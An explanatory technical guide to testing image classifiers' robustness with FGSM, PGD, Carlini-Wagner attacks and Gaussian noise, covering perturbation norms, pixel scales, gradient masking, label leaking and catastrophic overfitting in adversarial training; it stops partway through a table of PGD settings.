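# Testing image classifiers with FGSM, PGD, Carlini-Wagner and Gaussian noise, and choosing how large the perturbations should be

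## What the four perturbations measure, and the units they are measured in

An image classifier is a program, usually a neural network, that assigns a picture to one of a fixed set of classes. Researchers test how stable its answers are by changing pictures slightly and counting the new mistakes. The perturbation, written δ, is the array of changes they add to a picture's pixel values. Four standard ways to produce it are the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), projected gradient descent (PGD), the Carlini-Wagner attack and random Gaussian noise. The first three are called attacks because they search for a change that causes an error, whereas Gaussian noise is generated at random.

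In 2013 Christian Szegedy and colleagues found that a carefully chosen change, too small for a person to notice, could make a leading network misclassify a picture. A picture altered this way is usually called an adversarial example. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, stressed another part of that finding, that the same adversarial example often fools several models, even ones with different architectures or training data.

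Testers look for these pictures for several reasons. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) begins with security, since someone may profit from making a filter pass a forbidden image. Searching for failures also helps test reliability where nobody is hostile, because random trials are poor at exposing rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion cases, a million random trials have just under a 0.1% chance of catching the failure, whereas a deliberate search may find it directly. Perturbations also separate models that score alike on ordinary test images and show developers where a model goes wrong.

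### Images, logits and gradients

A classifier receives a picture as a list of n numbers, x = (x₁, …, xₙ), with one number per pixel for greyscale and three for colour. CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, contains 32-by-32-pixel pictures, so n = 3 × 32 × 32 = 3,072. Pictures from ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes, usually enter the network at 224 by 224 pixels, so n = 150,528. Each number runs from 0 (no intensity) to 1 (full intensity) unless stated otherwise.

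The network turns these n numbers into one score per class, called a logit, and predicts the class with the highest logit. The softmax function converts the logits into probabilities, which are positive and sum to 1. A loss function then measures how poorly the output matches the correct label y. The common choice, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. It is 0.11 when that probability is 0.9 and 2.3 when it is 0.1.

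Training adjusts the model's parameters to lower the loss, whereas an attack keeps the parameters fixed and changes the image, typically to raise the loss. It uses the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, a list of n numbers that give the rate at which the loss changes as each pixel value rises. If the entry for one pixel value is +2, raising that value by one grey level, 1/255, raises the loss by about 0.008. If the entry is −2, lowering the value by the same amount has the same effect. Backpropagation, which is also used in training, computes all n entries in one backward pass through the network. This requires access to the model's parameters, so FGSM, PGD and Carlini-Wagner in their usual form are white-box attacks. Testing with Gaussian noise requires only the model's predictions.

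### Three questions

FGSM and PGD search within a fixed distance of the original image for a perturbation that makes the model misclassify it. The tester sets this maximum distance, called the perturbation budget ε. FGSM takes a single step, so it is faster but less thorough than PGD, which takes many. Both tests measure robust accuracy, the share of test images that the model still classifies correctly after the attack. At ε = 0, this equals clean accuracy, the share classified correctly with no perturbation.

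The Carlini-Wagner attack searches for the smallest change to each picture that causes an error, and returns the size of that change as a distance. The tester does not set ε. Testing with Gaussian noise measures how often the prediction becomes wrong when every pixel value receives an independent random change with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, the noise level.

Carlini and colleagues write the two questions about attacks as formulas. The first is the average, over test pictures, of the largest loss that any allowed perturbation can produce. The second is the average distance from a test picture to the nearest misclassified picture. Usually neither can be computed exactly, because that would require searching every possible perturbation. The average effect of noise is much easier to compute, and a few hundred or a few thousand samples give a good estimate.

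Any error an attack finds is real and can be checked, but an attack that finds nothing may have failed because no error exists within ε or because the search was too weak. Measured robust accuracy can therefore be higher than the true value on the tested pictures, but not lower. Similarly, Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, treat the distance an attack returns as an upper bound on the true minimum.

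Scionis and colleagues also use distances to calculate robust accuracy, counting a picture as robust at ε if the distance found for it exceeds ε. For example, if a model misclassifies two of ten pictures before any perturbation, the distance for those two is 0. Suppose the attack finds errors at distances below 0.5 for four more pictures, and only at distances above 0.5 for the remaining four. Clean accuracy is then 80%, and robust accuracy at ε = 0.5 is 40%. One Carlini-Wagner run gives robust accuracy for every ε, while FGSM and PGD need a new run for each ε.

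| Perturbation | Question | Control parameter | Norm | Cost per picture | Reported number |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM | Is there an error within ε? (quick check) | ε | ℓ∞ | one forward and one backward pass | robust accuracy at ε |
| PGD | Is there an error within ε? (thorough search) | ε, with step size, steps and restarts | ℓ∞ or ℓ2 | one forward and one backward pass per step, times restarts | robust accuracy at ε |
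| Carlini-Wagner | How far away is the nearest error? | no ε; a constant c weighs causing an error against staying close | usually ℓ2 | one forward and one backward pass per step, tens to thousands of steps, often for several values of c | mean or median distance |
| Gaussian noise | How often do random changes cause errors? | σ | no fixed limit; ℓ2 length near σ√n | one forward pass per random draw | accuracy at σ |

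The attacks differ by orders of magnitude in how much computation they need. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (2026) uses FGSM as its main gradient-based test and calls it practical because it takes about as much computation as one forward and backward pass. Scionis and colleagues count each forward or backward pass as one query. By that count, FGSM takes 2 queries, a ten-step PGD run takes 20, and AutoAttack, a fixed sequence of four attacks used as a standard test of robust accuracy, takes up to 7,566.

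Software defaults do not make the four perturbations comparable in size. Torchattacks, a Python library that implements all of them, sets ε to 8/255 for FGSM and PGD and σ to 0.1 for Gaussian noise. Its Carlini-Wagner attack has no ε. A σ of 0.1 is 25.5 grey levels, so a tester who uses the defaults compares noise with a typical change of about 25 grey levels to FGSM and PGD attacks that can change each value by at most 8.

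*Extending ZACH-ViT to Robust Medical Imaging*, a 2026 study of medical image classifiers, ran FGSM and PGD at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, then averaged each attack's results over the four budgets. These averages can be used to rank models, but they don't show how a model performs at a particular budget, such as 8/255.

### Targeted and untargeted attacks

An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives the specific wrong label the tester chose beforehand. Robust accuracy is usually defined as an untargeted measure.

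The choice of target class changes the measured distances. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, reported results for a random wrong class, the easiest wrong class and the hardest. On ImageNet they approximated the easiest and hardest by sampling 100 of the 1,000 classes. The easiest class is the one an ideal untargeted attack would find. Its mean distance also includes images the model already misclassifies, which need no change. If clean accuracy is 80%, these are a fifth of the images. Mean distances from different papers are not comparable until the reader knows how each paper chose the target.

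In theory, the untargeted task is easier, since every targeted success is also an untargeted one. In practice, many untargeted attacks lower the model's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in some other class, and Carlini and colleagues point out that the two searches can end at different perturbations. On CIFAR-10, a tester can run nine targeted attacks on each picture, one per wrong class, and count an error if any of them makes the model misclassify it. This takes nine times as much computation as a single untargeted run, but sometimes finds errors that the untargeted run misses.

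The distinction also explains why published formulas for FGSM differ in sign. Goodfellow and colleagues use a plus sign because their version increases the loss for the correct label, while Carlini and Wagner use a minus sign because theirs decreases the loss for the target label.

### The ℓ∞ and ℓ2 norms

A budget means nothing without a rule for measuring the perturbation. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change made to any single pixel value:

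‖δ‖∞ = max(|δ₁|, …, |δₙ|).

Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, every value in the picture may move by up to eight grey levels, and all of them may do so at once. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of the perturbation:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δₙ²).

An ℓ2 limit caps the total change to the image, whether the attack makes a few large changes or many small ones. Carlini and Wagner describe this norm as "root-mean-square", which can mislead because their formula does not divide by n, the number of input values. A true root-mean-square change is smaller by a factor of √n, about 55 on CIFAR-10.

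If every value changes by the same amount a, then ‖δ‖₂ = a√n. On CIFAR-10, √n is √3,072 ≈ 55.4, so a change of 8/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.0314 × 55.4 ≈ 1.74. An ℓ2 budget of 0.5 spread evenly allows a change of 0.5 / 55.4 ≈ 0.0090 per value, or about 2.3/255. On 224 by 224 ImageNet pictures, √n is about 388, so a change of 4/255 in every value has an ℓ2 length of about 6.1. This is three and a half times the length of the CIFAR-10 change, although each value changes by half as much, because there are 49 times as many values. ℓ2 budgets for pictures of different sizes can be compared only after dividing each by its √n.

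These conversions assume an even spread, but an ℓ2 attack can change some values more than others. With a budget of 0.5, it could change a single value by 0.5, which is half the full range, or change 254 of the 3,072 values by 8/255 each. The single-value change would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, while a change of 8/255 to every value would stay within the ℓ∞ budget but exceed the ℓ2 budget. A model's robust accuracy under one of these budgets therefore does not determine its robust accuracy under the other.

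Two perturbations with nearly the same ℓ2 length may also differ in their effect on the picture, with one leaving a 3 legible and the other replacing it with an 8. MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, has 28 by 28 greyscale pictures, so a change of 0.3 in every value has an ℓ2 length of 0.3 × 28 = 8.4. Carlini and colleagues note that people can often still read a digit after such a change. They also put the median ℓ2 distance from a digit to the most similar picture of a different digit at under 9.

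Gaussian noise has no maximum, but when the number of pixel values n is in the thousands, its ℓ2 length stays close to σ√n. On CIFAR-10, noise with σ = 8/255 therefore has a length of about 1.74, the same as changing every pixel value by 8/255. Its largest single change is typically near 30/255, so the noise would exceed an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 on almost every draw.

All of these lengths are slight overestimates for real pictures. To keep a perturbed picture valid, the software clips any value below 0 or above 1, so a pixel that is already white cannot get brighter.

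### Pixel scales

The numerical size of a perturbation depends on the pixel scale. Image files store each value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and most attack code divides by 255 to obtain the [0, 1] scale. Many networks then expect normalised values, which the code computes by subtracting a mean from each colour channel and dividing by a standard deviation. SecML's *Evasion Attacks on ImageNet* lists the usual constants for ImageNet models, which are means of 0.485, 0.456 and 0.406 and standard deviations of 0.229, 0.224 and 0.225 for red, green and blue.

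| Scale | One grey level | A change of 8/255 on [0, 1] becomes |
|---|---|---|
| [0, 255] | 1 | 8 |
| [0, 1] | 0.0039 | 0.031 |
| normalised (ImageNet, red channel) | 0.017 | 0.137 |

Papers do not always state which scale ε is on. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, give ε = 0.3 for MNIST and ε = 8 for CIFAR-10. The 8 is in grey levels, which is 0.031 on the [0, 1] scale, or about a tenth of the MNIST budget. Goodfellow and colleagues demonstrated FGSM on a picture of a panda with ε = 0.007, which they describe as the smallest step of an 8-bit image after their network converts it to real numbers. On the [0, 1] scale that step is 0.0039. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) reprints the panda with ε = 0.007 in the caption, and a reader who assumes the [0, 1] scale would take it for nearly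 two grey levels instead of one.

The size of Gaussian noise also depends on the scale of the pixel values. *CCAR* (2026) adds its noise to normalised images but states its FGSM and PGD budgets in units of 1/255. With the ImageNet constants, a σ of 0.1 on normalised values would be just under 6 grey levels, compared with 25.5 on the [0, 1] scale.

The most common mistake in code is to apply a budget meant for [0, 1] pixel values to normalised values. With the ImageNet constants, an ε of 8/255 then permits a real change of only about 1.8 grey levels, and the model looks far more robust than it is. Clipping normalised values to [0, 1] also destroys much of the picture, because the red values run from about −2.1 to 2.2. SecML avoids both problems by putting the normalisation inside the model, so that the attack and its limits apply to ordinary pixel values.

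Mixing up [0, 1] and [0, 255] has more obvious effects. With an ε of 8 on a [0, 1] picture, the attack can set any pixel to any value, and robust accuracy falls towards zero. If ε is 8/255 but the picture is on the [0, 255] scale, the attack can change each pixel by only about a thirtieth of a grey level, so robust accuracy barely differs from clean accuracy. A few lines of code can check the perturbation size directly by converting the attacked picture back to [0, 1], subtracting the original, and multiplying the largest absolute difference by 255. For FGSM at 8/255, the result should be 8.

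## FGSM: one step along the sign of the gradient

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) computes the gradient of the loss once, then moves each pixel value by ε, up where the gradient entry is positive and down where it is negative:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, y)).

Here J is the loss for the correct label y, ∇ₓJ is its gradient with respect to the image, and the sign function turns each entry into +1, −1 or 0. Goodfellow and colleagues derived the formula by treating the loss as linear in the pixel values near the image. If this approximation is accurate, no other perturbation within the same ℓ∞ budget raises the loss more. FGSM's best-known failures occur where the loss is not approximately linear.

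### Why the sign of the gradient is the best step

Write g for the gradient. If the loss is linear around x, a perturbation δ changes it by

J(x + δ) − J(x) = g₁δ₁ + … + gₙδₙ.

An ℓ∞ budget lets each δᵢ range from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so each term gᵢδᵢ can be maximised separately. It is largest when δᵢ = ε · sign(gᵢ), where it equals ε|gᵢ|. The loss then rises by ε(|g₁| + … + |gₙ|). A pixel value with a gradient entry of 0.001 therefore moves as far as one with an entry of 2.

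*Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (Andriushchenko and Flammarion, 2020) states that FGSM finds the best perturbation if the gradient is the same at every point within ε of the picture. FGSM also finds the best perturbation for logistic regression, even though the loss is curved, because the loss depends on the picture only through a linear score. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a logistic regression model to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on the original digits and 99% under FGSM at ε = 0.25.

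### A worked example with clipping

Suppose a picture has four pixel values and a classifier computes the score s = w₁x₁ + … + w₄x₄ + 1.65, predicting class A if s is positive and class B if it is negative. The picture below belongs to class A and scores 0.60, so the prediction is correct. The loss rises as the score falls, so the gradient has the opposite sign to the weights. With ε = 0.1, FGSM gives:

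| Pixel | Value x | Weight w | Sign of gradient | x after the step | x after clipping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | − | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.30 | −1 | + | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| 3 | 0.05 | 3 | − | −0.05 | 0.00 |
| 4 | 0.95 | −2 | + | 1.05 | 1.00 |
| Score | 0.60 | | | −0.20 | 0.05 |

The full step lowers the score by 0.1 × (2 + 1 + 3 + 2) = 0.8 and causes an error, but two of the new values lie outside the valid range. After clipping, the score falls by only 0.55 and the prediction stays correct. Without clipping, the test would have counted an error that no valid picture produces.

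Clipping is optional in CleverHans, a software library of attacks, so a tester has to check the setting. The library's manual, *Technical Report on the cleverhans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library* (Papernot, Faghri and colleagues, 2018), omits the sign function from the FGSM formula. Code written from that formula would change each value in proportion to its gradient entry, so the largest change would no longer equal ε.

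### Why small changes add up

The unclipped fall of 0.8 equals εmn, where m is the mean absolute weight (2) and n is the number of pixel values (4). Goodfellow and colleagues used this formula to explain why tiny changes can cause misclassification. The ℓ∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε however many pixels the image has, but the effect on the score grows with n. With m = 0.01 and ε = 8/255, the score of a linear model moves by about 0.96 on a CIFAR-10 image and about 47 on a 224 by 224 ImageNet image. This comparison holds m fixed, and the score would move less on the larger image if the model for it had smaller weights.

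Random changes mostly cancel out. If every value moves up or down by ε at random, the effect on the score averages zero and has a typical size of εm√n when all weights have the same magnitude. On CIFAR-10, that is about 1/55 of the effect of FGSM.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples arise because neural networks behave almost linearly, whereas researchers had often blamed extreme nonlinearity. Neural networks are not linear, but designers favour components that are nearly so because they are easier to train. One example is the rectified linear unit, which passes positive values unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. If networks are close to linear over short distances, a single step computed from the gradient should be enough to fool them.

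Their results supported this for models trained in the usual way. On MNIST they used ε = 0.25, about 64 grey levels, because people can still read digits changed this much. A shallow softmax classifier, which has no hidden layers, misclassified 99.9% of the perturbed digits. A maxout network, whose units each output the largest of several linear functions, misclassified 89.4%, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A convolutional maxout network misclassified 87.15% of perturbed CIFAR-10 pictures at ε = 0.1. That ε applies to preprocessed values with a standard deviation of about 0.5, so it does not correspond to 25.5 grey levels.

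Goodfellow and colleagues then tried adversarial training, giving equal weight to the loss on each original picture and on its FGSM version, which they recomputed as the model changed. The maxout network's error under FGSM fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training on random noise with the same maximum change per pixel did almost nothing, leaving error rates of 86.2% and 90.4% for two kinds of noise. So the direction of the perturbations mattered as well as their size. But the 17.9% was measured with the same one-step attack used in training, so it does not show how the model would do against a stronger attack.

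### Targeted, ℓ2 and random-start versions

The targeted version lowers the loss for a chosen wrong class t:

x′ = x − ε · sign(∇ₓJ(x, t)).

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial Machine Learning at Scale*, usually chose the class that the model considered least likely.

Under an ℓ2 budget, moving one pixel leaves less for the others, so the best step on a linear loss follows the gradient itself:

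x′ = x + ε · g / ‖g‖₂.

In the four-pixel example, the unclipped FGSM perturbation has an ℓ2 length of 0.2. An ℓ2 step of the same length changes the four values by 0.094, 0.047, 0.141 and 0.094, and lowers the score by 0.85, compared with 0.80 for FGSM. The largest change, 0.141, is to the pixel with the largest weight and exceeds the ℓ∞ limit of 0.1.

A third version takes a random step before computing the gradient, in case the gradient at the original picture is misleading. *Ensemble Adversarial Training* (Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues, 2017) moves every value up or down by α at random, then takes an FGSM step of size ε − α from the new point. The total change stays within ε, and the attack still needs only one gradient. In attacks targeting the least likely class, with α = ε/2 and ε = 16/256, adding the random step raised the error rate of an ordinary ImageNet model, Inception v3, from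 69.6% to 80.0%.

The random step does not always help. *Bilateral Adversarial Training* (2018) found that starting with a random step weakened its one-step attack. FGSM takes little compute with or without the random step, so a tester can run both versions and count an error if either succeeds.

### Gradient masking

FGSM relies on a linear approximation of the loss, which gets worse with distance, yet it moves almost every pixel value by the full ε. If the loss surface curves, the step can miss a nearby adversarial example or overshoot it. At ε = 8/255, even Kurakin and colleagues' undefended Inception v3 kept 27.2% accuracy under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, compared with 1.8% under repeated small steps.

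Training on one-step attacks can make the problem much worse. Tramèr and colleagues point out that a model can reach a low training loss in two ways. It can classify every picture within ε correctly, or its loss surface can bend so sharply around each picture that the one-step attack no longer finds the errors. The second outcome is a form of gradient masking, in which nearby errors still exist but the gradients don't help an attack find them.

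They found masking in an Inception v3 that Kurakin and colleagues had trained on one-step attacks. The model misclassified 22.0% of clean pictures and 26.6% under the one-step attack at 16/256, so it looked almost immune. Adding a random step before the gradient step raised the error rate to 64.8%. Two gradient steps without a random start reached only 58.3%, so a random first step worked better than one along the gradient at the original picture. The model's gradients were larger on average than the ordinary model's (0.17 against 0.10), so they had not vanished, but a one-step perturbation had little in common with one from a multi-step attack.

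Perturbations computed on a different model, Inception v4, also caused more errors (36.3%) than those computed from the trained model's own gradients. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who can read a model's gradients should do at least as well as one who cannot. Goodfellow and colleagues had already found a small difference of this kind: their adversarially trained maxout network misclassified 19.6% of the examples made for the original network and 17.9% of those made for the adversarially trained network itself.

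### Label leaking

A model can score higher under FGSM than on clean pictures. Kurakin and colleagues trained an Inception v3 model on ImageNet pictures perturbed with FGSM, and measured 76.6% accuracy on clean pictures and 88.7% under FGSM at ε = 8/255. A proper attack can't raise accuracy, because leaving the picture unchanged is always within the budget.

They called the effect label leaking. FGSM uses the correct label to compute its perturbation, and the pattern from a single step is regular enough that the model can learn to infer the label from it. When they instead trained and tested a model on perturbations targeting the least likely class, accuracy at 8/255 was 73.4%, below its clean accuracy of 77.3%. The effect also disappeared with iterative attacks. They recommend replacing the correct label in the FGSM formula with the model's own prediction.

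This may not always be enough. *Cascade Adversarial Machine Learning Regularized with a Unified Embedding* (2017) found label leaking even when the attack had no access to the correct labels, and argued that one-step adversarial training naturally causes it. On a model trained this way, an FGSM step can lower the loss instead of raising it.

### Catastrophic overfitting

Adversarial training with PGD is slow because every training batch needs several gradient computations. FGSM needs only one, but training on it can fail abruptly. Accuracy under PGD falls to near zero, often within one epoch (a pass through the training data), while accuracy under FGSM stays high or rises. *Fast is better than free* (Wong, Rice and Kolter, 2020) named this failure catastrophic overfitting.

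The models were trained on CIFAR-10 at ε = 8/255 and tested using 50-step PGD with ten random restarts. In the random-start versions, each perturbation starts at a random point within ε, moves one step, and is clipped if it exceeds ε.

| Attack used in training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD | Training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FGSM, no random start, step 8/255 | 85.18% | 0.00% | 12 min |
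| FGSM, random start, step 8/255 | 85.32% | 44.01% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 10/255 | 83.81% | 46.06% | 12 min |
| FGSM, random start, step 16/255 | 86.05% | 0.00% | 12 min |
| PGD, seven steps | 82.46% | 50.69% | 69 min |

Clean accuracy gives no hint of the failure, since the two models with no robustness have higher clean accuracy than the PGD-trained one.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked the collapse in a ResNet-18 trained with plain FGSM at 8/255. Around epoch 23, accuracy under PGD fell from 40.1% to 0.0%, while accuracy under FGSM rose from 43.5% to 86.7%. They also measured the cosine between the loss gradients at a picture and at a random point within ε of it, which is 1 if the loss is linear there. This cosine fell from 0.95 to 0.05, so the loss was no longer close to linear, which it must be for FGSM to be accurate.

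The collapse sets in above a certain ε, which depends on the dataset and the training method. In their CIFAR-10 experiments, plain FGSM training worked up to 6/255. A random start extended this to 9/255, but at 10/255 accuracy under PGD was 0%. On SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, all the methods they compared performed about equally well up to 4/255. On ImageNet, they saw no collapse at 2/255 or 4/255. At 6/255, the random-start version collapsed after three epochs and plain FGSM did not, but they ran the ImageNet experiments with only one random seed. Wong and colleagues found that the learning-rate schedule and the number of epochs also matter, so another training run could collapse at a lower ε.

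The random start seems to help mainly by making the perturbations smaller, although Wong and colleagues had credited their greater variety. Andriushchenko and Flammarion tested the effect of size by training with plain FGSM at a step of 7/255, about the average size the random-start version produces. They stopped each run before collapse and measured 45.35% accuracy under PGD, compared with 45.60% with the random start and 36.35% with plain FGSM at the full 8/255.

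### Research on fast adversarial training in 2025 and 2026

*Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See* (Pan, 2026) examines what changes inside a CIFAR-10 model during the collapse, using copies saved every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. Pan then moved the weights in small steps from their running average, which was still robust, to those of the collapsed model. The training loss changed by at most 7.5%, while robust accuracy fell by about 70% or more. Minimizing the training loss therefore put almost no pressure on the model to return to the robust weights.

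Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Backdoor Mechanism Hidden Behind Catastrophic Overfitting in Fast Adversarial Training*, compare the collapse to a backdoor, a hidden pattern that makes a model give a particular answer. In their account, FGSM perturbations develop a pattern for each class, and the model learns to rely on it. One of their collapsed models scored 76.62% under FGSM and 0.00% under ten-step PGD, even though it was trained with a random start. *Identifying and Understanding Cross-Class Features in Adversarial Training* (2025) finds that the collapsed model almost completely loses features that several classes share. These accounts are compatible and may describe the same event at different levels.

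Two of the 2026 papers also offer practical tools. *SORA* (Teymourian, Moslemi and colleagues, 2026) compares the gradient used to build each perturbation with the gradient at the perturbed picture. Training already computes nearly everything this requires. In one run, agreement between the two gradients began to fall about 50 batches before accuracy under FGSM visibly diverged from accuracy under PGD. Pan instead resets the weights to their running average whenever validation accuracy under ten-step PGD drops more than 8 points below its best. This does not rescue plain FGSM training, because the running average drifts too. With a modified one-step method that had collapsed in half of its runs without resets, all four runs with resets avoided collapse, although Pan calculates that this is consistent with a collapse rate as high as 53%.

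Fast training can come close to PGD training on CIFAR-10. In *FastAT Benchmark*, Pan and Yao (2026) trained the same network with more than twenty methods at a perturbation size of 8/255 and tested the results with AutoAttack. The best fast method, NuAT, reached 50.10% robust accuracy after 49 minutes, while PGD training with averaged weights reached 50.49% after 117 minutes. Plain FGSM training took 33 minutes and reached 37.28%, using the checkpoint with the best validation accuracy under PGD. The ranking changes with the dataset. On CIFAR-100, NuAT reached only 14.41%, against 26.90% for the same PGD method.

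### What FGSM is still good for

FGSM works well as a first check because a poor result is conclusive, since a stronger attack can only lower the accuracy further. A good result proves little, because the model may still fail against an iterative attack. At ε = 8/255, a model that Kurakin and colleagues trained on one-step attacks was 74.5% accurate under a one-step attack towards the least likely class, but 3.0% accurate under the iterative version.

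Running FGSM and PGD at the same ε can also reveal faults in a test. PGD should cause at least as many errors as FGSM, and if it causes fewer, its settings are probably wrong. When adversarial training has worked, the two accuracies can be close. Andriushchenko and Flammarion, for example, measured 43.5% under FGSM and 40.1% under PGD just before the collapse. High accuracy under FGSM with almost none under PGD suggests masking or catastrophic overfitting. Accuracy that is higher under FGSM than on clean images suggests label leaking or a coding error, such as a reversed sign.

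The PGD run needs enough steps to expose the collapse. Pan's collapsed model had a robust accuracy of 86% against three steps of 2/255, but ten-step PGD broke it. Trying FGSM at several smaller values of ε takes little compute and may also help, since Teymourian and colleagues found that a collapsed model trained at 8/255 did well under FGSM at 6/255 but poorly at 2/255.

Training with FGSM can save more than half the computing time, provided the developer monitors accuracy under PGD throughout. The finished model still needs a test with a stronger attack, because this monitoring can miss a failure. In one of Pan's unprotected runs, validation accuracy under ten-step PGD stayed high although robustness on the test set had collapsed.

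## PGD: many small steps inside a fixed limit

Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and computes a new gradient after each one, so it can follow the curved loss surfaces on which FGSM tends to fail. If a step takes the image outside the perturbation budget, PGD projects it back to the nearest allowed image. The word "descent" comes from optimisation, which usually aims to lower a function, but an untargeted attack raises the loss.

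### The algorithm

For an ℓ∞ budget ε and a step size α, PGD works as follows:

1. Add a random number between −ε and ε to each pixel value, then clip the picture to [0, 1].
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current picture.
3. Raise each value by α where its gradient entry is positive, and lower it by α where the entry is negative.
4. If a value is now more than ε from its original value, set it to the nearer limit (the original plus or minus ε).
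5. Clip the picture to [0, 1] again.
6. Repeat lines 2 to 5 for the chosen number of steps.
7. Start again from a new random point as often as the test allows, and count an error if any run makes the model misclassify the picture.

Lines 2 to 5 in one formula are

xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇ₓJ(xₜ, y))),

where Π stands for the projection and the clipping. The projection must use the original picture as its centre. Code that centres it on the previous step lets the perturbation grow without limit.

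If PGD attacks a pixel with an original grey level of 100, using ε = 8/255 and α = 2/255, the pixel can end anywhere from 92 to 108. A random start that adds 5 would put it at 105.

| | Sign of gradient | After the step | After projection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random start | | | 105 |
| Step 1 | + | 107 | 107 |
| Step 2 | + | 109 | 108 |
| Step 3 | − | 106 | 106 |

The sign can change at step 3 because the best direction for this pixel depends on all the other pixels, which have also moved. FGSM would have set the pixel to 92 or 108 and left it there.

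Under an ℓ2 budget, each step is the ℓ2 version of the FGSM step, with length α. If the total perturbation becomes longer than ε, the projection scales it down to length ε. With ε = 0.5, for example, the projection multiplies every entry of a perturbation of length 0.6 by 0.5/0.6, or about 0.83.

The loss can fall from one step to the next, so the last image is not always the most damaging. A careful implementation checks the prediction after every step or keeps the image with the highest loss. Restarts need to cover only the images for which no attack has succeeded yet, which saves a lot of computation on weak models.

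### The min-max problem and the case for PGD

Mądry and colleagues made PGD the standard attack by writing robust training as two nested problems:

min over θ of E [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of J(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here θ stands for the model's parameters and E for the average over pictures and their labels. The inner problem, the attack, is to find the allowed perturbation with the highest loss. The outer problem, training, is to find parameters that keep that loss low. If the inner maximum is small for a picture, no allowed perturbation can make the model misclassify it.

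They attacked each training picture with PGD and then updated the parameters using the gradient at the perturbed picture. Danskin's theorem implies that this gradient gives a descent direction for the outer problem if the loss is smooth and the attack finds the true maximum. Neither condition holds exactly for neural networks, but the adversarial loss still fell steadily during training.

The approach depends on PGD coming close to the inner maximum. A network's loss has many local maxima, points from which no small change raises it further, and PGD could stop at one well below the inner maximum. To check this, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points around each of a few MNIST and CIFAR-10 pictures, continuing each run until the loss stopped rising. The runs ended far apart, at about the distance expected between two random points in the allowed region, but for each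 picture and network the final losses were tightly clustered, with no outliers.

"Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks" conjectured that no first-order attack, meaning one that uses only gradients of the loss, would find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does. This would make PGD a "universal" first-order adversary, and a model that withstood it would withstand every other first-order attack.

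The evidence has limits, some of which the paper states. Isolated higher maxima could still exist. If 100,000 random starts all miss such a maximum, a tester can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 3 starts in 100,000 lead to it. The experiment also used few pictures and only the cross-entropy loss, and it could not address attacks that work without gradients.

The conjecture has held up fairly well for their own models. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, introduced AutoAttack and measured 44.04% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 model, 3 points below the published figure they compared it with. On the MNIST model, accuracy was 90.57% under their gradient attacks and 88.56% under a random search that uses no gradients. On many other defences, PGD with the cross-entropy loss missed most of the errors.

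### The 2017 results

Mądry and colleagues trained and tested at ε = 8/255 on CIFAR-10 and ε = 0.3 on MNIST. Their results are now mainly of historical interest, but they show how much measured accuracy depends on the amount of computation used to search for errors.

| Dataset | Attack | Restarts | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | none | | 87.3% |
| CIFAR-10 | FGSM | | 56.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 7 steps | 1 | 50.0% |
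| CIFAR-10 | PGD, 20 steps | 1 | 45.8% |
| MNIST | none | | 98.8% |
| MNIST | FGSM | | 95.6% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 1 | 93.2% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 1 | 91.8% |
| MNIST | PGD, 40 steps | 20 | 90.4% |
| MNIST | PGD, 100 steps | 20 | 89.3% |

The seven-step attack on CIFAR-10 was also used in training. Thirteen more steps of the same size lowered accuracy by another 4.2 percentage points. On MNIST, the weakest PGD run used 40 gradient computations per picture and produced an error rate of 6.8%, while the strongest attack used 2,000 and produced 10.7%. Reporting only the weakest run would have missed more than a third of the errors that the strongest one found.

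For comparison, the same MNIST architecture with ordinary training scored 99.2% on clean digits and 6.4% under FGSM. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, so robust training lowered clean accuracy by about 8 points. Robust training also required large networks. Small networks trained against PGD predicted the same class for every picture, although they could learn the task from clean pictures.

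### Choosing the step size, steps and restarts

A pixel may have to move from one limit to the other, a distance of 2ε. The number of steps times α should therefore be at least 2ε, and preferably several times that, so that the attack can also change direction. *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) uses 20 and 100 steps of ε/10, which is typical of current papers.

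| Test | ε | α | Steps | Farthest a pixel can travel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mądry and colleagues, CIFAR-10, as in training | 8/255 | 2/255 | 7 | 1.75ε |
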